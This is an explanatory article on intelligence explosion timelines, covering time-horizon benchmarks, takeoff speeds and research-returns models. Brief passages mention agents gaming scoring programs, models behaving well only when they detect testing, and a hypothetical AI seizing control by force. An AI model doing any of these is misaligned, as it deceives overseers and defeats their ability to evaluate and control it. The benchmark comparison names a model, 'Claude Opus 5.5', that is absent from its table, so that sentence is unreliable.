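# Intelligence explosion timelines: how the transition to superintelligence could move at different speeds across fields and organisations

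## What is an intelligence explosion, and how could one be uneven?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. AI systems would do the research that improves AI, and the improved systems would then do that research better or faster. Researchers disagree about whether this feedback loop would speed up or fade out. They also disagree about how far and how quickly its effects would spread beyond the companies that build AI. AI research could speed up greatly while medicine, manufacturing or a rival company stayed closer to its old pace.

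The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

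Good's argument does not establish how large or quick each improvement would be, even if a machine can design a better successor. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down. The argument also assumes a machine that is better than people at everything from the start. Real AI systems have taken over some work, such as programming, but remain poor at other work, which is why a transition could be uneven.

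The definition now in use requires AI progress to accelerate, but no longer requires an ultraintelligent machine. It comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In their example, progress runs at ten times today's pace, so a year's worth takes about five weeks. They concede that there is still no precise test for when an explosion has begun. An earlier essay, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, uses a stricter definition, under which AI must speed up its own progress until the curve is close to vertical over a large range. A tenfold speed-up that soon levelled off would probably meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not the essay's.

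### What goes into AI research

AI research and development (R&D) is the work of producing better AI systems: having ideas, writing code, preparing data, running experiments, training models and checking the results. Some of the resulting progress is in software, which here covers algorithms, data, code and the way a laboratory organises its research. A common measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing hardware to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the chips. Hardware progress means better chips or more of them.

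Software improvements feed back into AI research much faster than hardware improvements. A company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. Better chip designs and bigger chip factories could add slower feedback loops.

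AI developers use computing hardware, or compute, for three purposes. They use training compute to build models, experimental compute to test research ideas (often on small models first), and inference compute to run finished models, including those that do research. Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce inference compute could support. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This estimate assumes that expert-quality AI systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that the company has enough useful work for all of them. The second assumption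 depends on experimental compute, because 20 million researchers sharing today's supply of chips for experiments would spend much of their time waiting to use them.

That queue is a bottleneck, a slow input or task that limits the whole because faster ones cannot replace it. Training runs may be another, since the longest take three months or more. Research also has diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance in a field tends to need more effort than the last. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required ever more researchers because their predecessors had already found the easy improvements. Economists use a single number, the returns to research effort (r), to weigh this tendency against the growth of the research workforce. If r is above 1, a fully automated research loop accelerates.

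Another measure, the time horizon, tracks how capable AI has become. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, popularised the measure and explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays experts to attempt a suite of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

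The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work unattended; the AI systems typically finish several times faster than the humans. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on any one task can be very different. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day's work by an employee who knows the project. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter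 for AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

AI progress can be very fast without exploding. If it is exponential, every doubling takes as long as the one before. In an explosion, growth is hyperbolic, which means the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates the second case with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the model, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. When computing speed doubles, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The table compares this with a technology that doubles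 every two years.

| Computing speed (start = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year reached, exponential | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Year reached, hyperbolic | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

The hyperbolic row follows the formula 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years. It doubles infinitely many times before year 4. For the first two years the rows are indistinguishable at the points shown, which makes it hard to tell from early data which curve the world is on.

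Ord doubts that anybody working on the subject expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit must take over before then. Physical limits on computation are an obvious example, but Ord points to a more mundane one, the time each round of improvement takes. Someone or something has to design a system, train it and set it to work before it can improve its successor. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, whether a week or an hour, growth may still outpace any exponential, but it can never reach infinity at a finite date. A hyperbola could still describe AI progress well across a very large range of capability before it fails, much as exponential growth describes the early spread of a population that later runs out of room. Doubling times can also shorten more gently than Solomonoff's do. In the central calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes about 76% as long as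 the last.

### Arrival, capability and impact

Discussions of AI's future often conflate three separate questions: when AI will reach some level, how fast it will improve from there, and how fast the world will change as a result.

A timeline forecasts when AI will reach a given level of capability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Takeoff is the period that follows, from AI that can do most AI research to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. An early start does not imply a fast takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report*, a study built around a model of economic growth, finds that for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a later arrival,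 because weaker systems did less to speed up progress beforehand.

The same study distinguishes two kinds of takeoff speed. One, capability takeoff, concerns what AI systems can do. The study mainly measures it as the number of years between when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that firms could adapt their work to it within a year if they made it a priority.

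Impact takeoff concerns AI's effects on the world. One measure of its speed is how long world economic growth takes to rise from 5% a year, already well above the recent 3%, to 20%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses a different measure. He would call a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. People would then see several years of very fast growth before the year in which the economy doubled.

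A fast takeoff in AI capability makes a fast takeoff in impact more likely, but either can be fast while the other is slow. Regulation and caution could keep very capable AI out of most of the economy, and if those barriers gave way over decades, the impact would be slow even though capability had risen quickly. Conversely, if people adopt advanced systems more readily than crude ones, years of improvement may affect the economy all at once. In the study's extreme case, rules block almost all of AI's economic effects until a system with its own goals takes control by force. Nobody could have seen this coming from economic statistics, which lag behind what AI can do even in milder cases.

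### Where the speeds could differ

A single figure for "AI capability" hides large differences between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. AI research may be one of the faster fields to advance, since it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best.

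Speeds could also differ between whole sectors of research and the economy, where progress depends on physical inputs such as laboratory equipment and bricks as well as on AI capability. In the growth model of the *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises economic output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. The report therefore predicts that takeoff speeds will vary between domains, depending on regulation and on how scarce physical equipment is. For example, a company could have superhuman planners for a product that its factories cannot yet make.

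The remaining differences are between organisations and between countries. Ord points out that automated research would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, but this does not settle whether the leader could keep its advantage. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes how three well-known commentators disagree. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, both expect an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky expects power to end up with one or a few systems and Christiano expects many comparable ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects many comparable systems and no explosion. An explosion could in principle speed up all the leading projects together. Much of the early acceleration might also be invisible from outside, because developers use their newest models for their own research before releasing them to the public (internal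 deployment).

### Why the order of changes matters

Depending on how these differences combine, the same technology can produce very different histories. The research organisation Forethought sketches several. In one, which *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives in a society much like today's, with the same main institutions and no practice in dealing with anything similar.

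In the "turbocharged economy", AI systems first take on steadily larger tasks across many industries. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people. Fortunes grow, and many workers lose their jobs. Companies and governments learn by trial and error how to handle AI agents of roughly human ability before an intelligence explosion begins in earnest.

Forethought thinks people give the silent path too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture. Its reasons are that technologies seldom improve in large jumps, that existing AI already seems close to what several big changes would require, and that adoption can be fast once a product is good enough. The newsletter edition, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, adds that about a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT's launch. That figure is weaker evidence against a silent explosion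 than against a world untouched by AI, because a billion people can use chatbots while hospitals, courts and ministries run much as before. The two paths can also overlap, since several changes can proceed in parallel at different speeds.

The argument for caring about the order is that it affects what society can learn along the way. Moderately powerful systems cause moderate harms, which people can study and respond to before stronger systems arrive. Ord warns that automated research could remove this opportunity by making the jump from one model release to the next much larger. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes a similar point about safety research, which is likely to be most useful when researchers can work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

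According to Forethought, a gradual economic transformation could leave a society richer, more experienced with AI and more willing to pay for safety, or it could leave one in turmoil, with mass unemployment and small groups making the important decisions out of sight. The order in which AI capabilities and safeguards arrive also matters within a single field. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but as Chan and colleagues observe, a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each recipient. Models with dangerous biological skills would make that imbalance worse if they arrived before adequate safeguards against misuse. Forethought thinks people can partly choose the order by investing in some technologies before others and by speeding or slowing their adoption.

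## In which kinds of work does AI improve fastest, and why?

AI improves fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. It is weaker at interpreting images and at work that requires judgement, though it is improving at both. The best-known unit for comparing such different kinds of work is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on it.

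### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with a program that scores the result. To estimate how long a task takes a human, METR usually collects about four attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) An AI agent tries every task six times. Agents sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, so human reviewers check suspicious runs and correct the scores.

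Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula that METR fits to the results. If a model succeeds with probability p on tasks that take a person t minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the logarithm falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The model would succeed about 35% of the time on tasks twice that long, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 26 minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore still fail more than a fifth of the time on half-hour tasks.

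The human times are the weak part of the procedure. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks are also scarce, with only 31 of the 228 taking eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of the resulting uncertainty. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

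The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the times people take to do the tasks as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong, but this has not been tested.

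Nguyen and Fithian make a different criticism, that equal multiples of time are not equal gains in ability. METR's formula assumes a straight-line relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in earlier years therefore came more easily than it appears on the chart. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to a straight line again, so this criticism does not undermine the growth of the past year.

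### Different levels, different speeds

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizons doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, still on mostly software tasks, which means horizons grow tenfold a year rather than a little over threefold. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Early in 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but the comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

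This is less certain outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in areas including mathematics, science questions, computer use and self-driving. The median doubling time for the time horizon was around four months, but the range ran from 2.5 to 17 months. Doubling every 2.5 months produces about 28-fold growth in a year, compared with 1.6-fold for doubling every 17 months. These results are well over a year old and the models have changed a great deal since, but the spread is still the clearest evidence that AI does not progress at a single rate.

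AI can improve quickly at work it is still bad at. The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and operating a computer by sight is a lag of only about two years if both horizons double every four months. A field where horizons double every 17 months falls further behind each year, even if AI starts out strong in it.

More recent evidence suggests that the latest speed-up is uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, but had too little older data to be sure.

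### Mathematics, vision and judgement

AI can advance far when conditions suit it, as in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in the proof checker Lean. Yet the same generation of models has trouble counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

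That question comes from a benchmark that Kelly and colleagues at Google built from tasks that are easy for people. They wrote candidate questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question that changed names, order or layout but needed the same skill. Four people attempted each original question without a calculator, search engine or AI, and the team kept a question only if at least three of them solved it. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. People answered the remaining originals correctly 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute.

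Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. They used the answers to estimate a model's chance of being right on a single try and on all 16 tries at a family of questions, with four tries at each of the family's four questions. The table gives both figures for five of the models, then the 16-try figure for two kinds of question.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
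|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Small gaps between models on one try become large when all 16 tries must be right, partly because each try adds another chance of error. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points over 16. If errors were random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than that because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model always gets wrong and half from questions that it sometimes gets right.

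The test does not show that people are more reliable than the best models. Nobody asked a person to answer 16 times, and someone who made random mistakes at the human rate would get all 16 answers right only about one time in five. The questions were also chosen to be difficult for models. The results do show that 73% of the models' wrong answers come from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting.

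People and models find different subjects hard. On the candidate questions, people scored lowest in mathematics and algorithms (76%) and highest in vision (84%). Models' scores on the final set ranged from 98% in mathematics to 83% in vision. Extra reasoning helps much less in vision than in mathematics. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-try score fell by 42.4 points in mathematics but only 3.1 in vision. This is probably because reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model missed in the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also exposed consistent weaknesses in models.

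Vision is improving quickly. The 16-try vision score doubled between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra made less than half as many errors by that measure as GPT-6 Astra. Poor vision is therefore probably not a permanent barrier.

Judgement is harder to measure because there is often no agreed answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but on METR's coding and optimisation tasks the models already match or beat the skilled people tested.

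### Why checkable work moves first

How companies train models explains much of why AI improves faster at some kinds of work than others. A model first learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Developers then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the steps behind successful attempts more likely.

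Developers can do more of this training when attempts take less time and money to score. Imagine that a model makes 1,000 attempts at a difficult programming problem and ten of them work. A test program can pick out those ten in minutes. If a specialist had to spend an hour on each attempt, scoring that one problem would take half a working year. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step of an argument written in its language. In hacking, a developer can check whether the model read the protected file. A business strategy or a new research direction may take years to produce results, and luck makes those results harder to judge.

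Fast improvement takes more than checkable answers. The question about the mugs has one correct answer, but models do worse on such questions than on algebra. One difference is the supply of training material. A computer can generate unlimited arithmetic and programming problems and work out the answers itself, whereas a person usually has to count the objects in a photograph. Models can also learn from enormous quantities of published code and mathematics, in which people have written down their reasoning, but far less material records what a technician's hands do at a laboratory bench.

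Tools matter for a similar reason. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again within seconds. It works more slowly in software designed for people, where it must first find the right button on the screen, and in a workshop, where it needs a robot, materials and time. Each delay leaves it with fewer attempts to learn from.

Checkable answers make rapid training possible, but progress also depends on where companies choose to spend their effort. Epoch AI observes that AI developers have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics. Programming is a large market, and developers know it from their own work. Epoch saw no acceleration on the WeirdML benchmark, even though its problems have numerical scores, perhaps because developers had not concentrated their training on problems of that form.

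The cost of running models also falls faster for some tasks than for others. In early 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A job that cost $1,000 would cost about $111 a year later at the slowest rate and about $1.11 at the fastest. The estimate is old for this field, and the fastest rates are not a sound basis for long-term projections. Still, the differences matter because a company can have AI try a cheap task hundreds of times and keep the best result.

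### From benchmarks to ordinary work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR writes clear instructions and gives the model what it needs, while employees deal with colleagues, vague aims and a long, unwritten history. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do, but the problem persists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

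Naam (2026) makes a sharper criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Naam finds that, for the same models, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is 33 times as long on the benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal use, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam's numbers imply that, around September 2026, AI succeeded 80% of the time inside these companies on tasks that take a person roughly ten minutes.

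The true gap is probably smaller than a factor of 33. METR had not measured the benchmark horizons, so Naam had to extrapolate them from a general index of AI ability. If the companies' estimates assume an employee who already knows the project, the same job would count as longer on METR's scale, which is based on newcomers. Some tasks that staff hand to an AI may also be impossible for anyone. These corrections could shrink the gap considerably, but they seem unlikely to close it.

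For an intelligence explosion, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or only a year and a half at METR's latest pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the 3.6-month doubling time does not apply to ordinary work. The gap's growth is the right thing to measure, but four months of data from one company is weak evidence for such a large conclusion.

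Skills learned in checkable work could plausibly carry over to work that is hard to check. A model that learns to debug programs also gets practice in planning, noticing contradictions and abandoning a bad approach, which are useful skills for a lawyer or a manager. Many uncheckable jobs also contain checkable parts, such as the calculations in a business plan. The improvement that Kinniment and colleagues found on hard-to-score tasks fits this view.

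However, training against an automatic test may also teach a model just to satisfy the test. *Humanity's First Exam* gives a mild example of learned habits getting in the way. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that had changed. The evidence so far seems to fit best with skills partly transferring from automatically tested tasks to open-ended work. This is enough to make models steadily more useful in open-ended work, but too little to justify applying the doubling time for software to everything else.

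### Why AI research comes early

AI research has most of the advantages described above, and few other professions have as many. Researchers write code, run it on computers they control and often get a numerical result, such as how quickly a program runs, how well a model predicts text or what it scores on a benchmark. The companies that would sell an automated researcher would also be the first to use it, and their staff can supply the training examples and judge the results.

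In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This figure probably overstates the newer model's value across a whole research job, because a program's running time is about as easy to check as research results get.

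Other parts of AI research have no quick, objective measure of success. Someone has to choose which questions deserve months of work, and a good choice may look bad until the end. A method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes an expensive training run. Safety research has the added difficulty that a model may behave well in a test only because it detects that it is being tested.

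Designing evaluations may be the most awkward case. An automated researcher can try thousands of changes to a training method, but it needs a good test to identify the improvements. With a poor test, it would quickly get better at the wrong thing. METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' attempts at designing evaluations, and until that changes, people will have to supply the tests that automated researchers use to measure their progress.

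## Could AI software improve itself faster and faster without more hardware?

Suppose AI systems could do all of AI research, including the parts that need judgement. Better software would then let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and they would improve the software again. But each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. Progress would accelerate only if the automated workforce grew faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

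### How many automated researchers could one company run?

Chan and colleagues reached their estimate of 20 million automated researchers by dividing OpenAI's daily supply of tokens by the number of tokens equivalent to one researcher's day of work. The second number, which is less certain, comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They allow for a tenfold error either way in this number, so the top of their range for the workforce is a hundred times the bottom. The range does not account for any error in the supply of tokens.

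The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), which estimated the token supply in two ways. The first was based on hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, which would be enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each, with an allowance for business customers, makes about 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two gave an estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

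The number of digital workers also depends on how many tokens count as a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. But on METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for eight hours of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. OpenAI's spending on compute had more than doubled in the year before, so the number is probably higher now.

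Even the low end of these ranges far exceeds the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ. However, the first systems able to replace researchers could need much more computation to run. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers the possibility that an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

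That handicap would probably not last long. Emberson and Roodman (2026) report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that fall must come from cheaper chips rather than better software. If the trend continued, a fixed budget would buy 100 times as many automated researchers in under two years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

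### More researchers against harder problems

A large workforce would speed up research, but the speed-up could still fade. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a simple example. At first a company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easy discoveries have already been made. The table shows what happens if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, or only one and a half times as many.

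| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if the number triples | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if the number rises by half | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If each needs 1.5 times as many, research still gets harder, but each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and in theory infinitely many would fit into eight months. If each needs exactly twice as many, the pace of progress stays constant.

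### The research equation

Chan and colleagues describe the same contest with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, which counts a better or faster researcher as more than one ordinary researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

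The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If β is 1, it halves every time A doubles.

Full automation changes this because the software now supplies the researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour is proportional to software quality, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

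growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the example with the papers, r is about 0.6 when progress fades and about 1.7 when it accelerates.

The assumption that E is proportional to A holds exactly for one kind of improvement, reducing the compute needed to run a model. If a model needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. But developers also find ways to train models with less compute, and they often use the compute they save to train a more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one. For those improvements, the assumption holds only if doubling training efficiency contributes as much to research as doubling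 the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this potentially questionable, and there is little evidence either way.

Ord argues that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion", where AI researchers become more numerous, rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because a company could also have its automated researchers make models smarter whenever that would help more.

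### Estimating r from past progress

The ratio r is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from the years when people did all the work. If effort in a field doubles every 12 months and its software quality doubles every 8 months, r is about 1.5.

The estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They examined three subfields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. To measure results, they took existing estimates of how quickly software in each subfield had become more efficient. To measure effort, they counted published papers. (Chan and colleagues describe this proxy as the number of different authors who published. Either count is a stand-in for the amount of research labour, which nobody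 recorded.)

Ho and Whitfill then used Bayesian statistics, which combines a starting assumption with data, to find plausible values of λ and β. They chose a broad starting assumption under which exponential growth was the typical outcome, to avoid favouring either an explosion or a fade-out. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% credible interval (the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability) is 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two subfields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in both. The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield, not a year-by-year record. They had to assume that progress was steady, and they consider the evidence for this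 quite weak.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of effort that did not involve papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, which puts growth in total research input at about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency improved about threefold a year. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This estimate is probably too low, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which has grown more slowly than OpenAI has. Including that research would lower the growth in effort and so raise r.

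Eth and Davidson had already argued in March 2025 that r was probably above 1. Their main evidence was an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4). Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson judged that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of hardware. They put the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stayed constant once AI could do all the research and that nobody stepped in to slow it down.

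In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind found similar evidence inconclusive but said developers should prepare for hyperbolic growth in software anyway. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a newer estimate of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but they are not independent, since many come from the same research group and use the same method.

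### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues work through an example using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.

In the example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. The first nine take about 17 months in total.

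The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The standard model rules this out, and both Ord and Tadepalli keep λ at 1 or below because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio of the two is still reasonably accurate.

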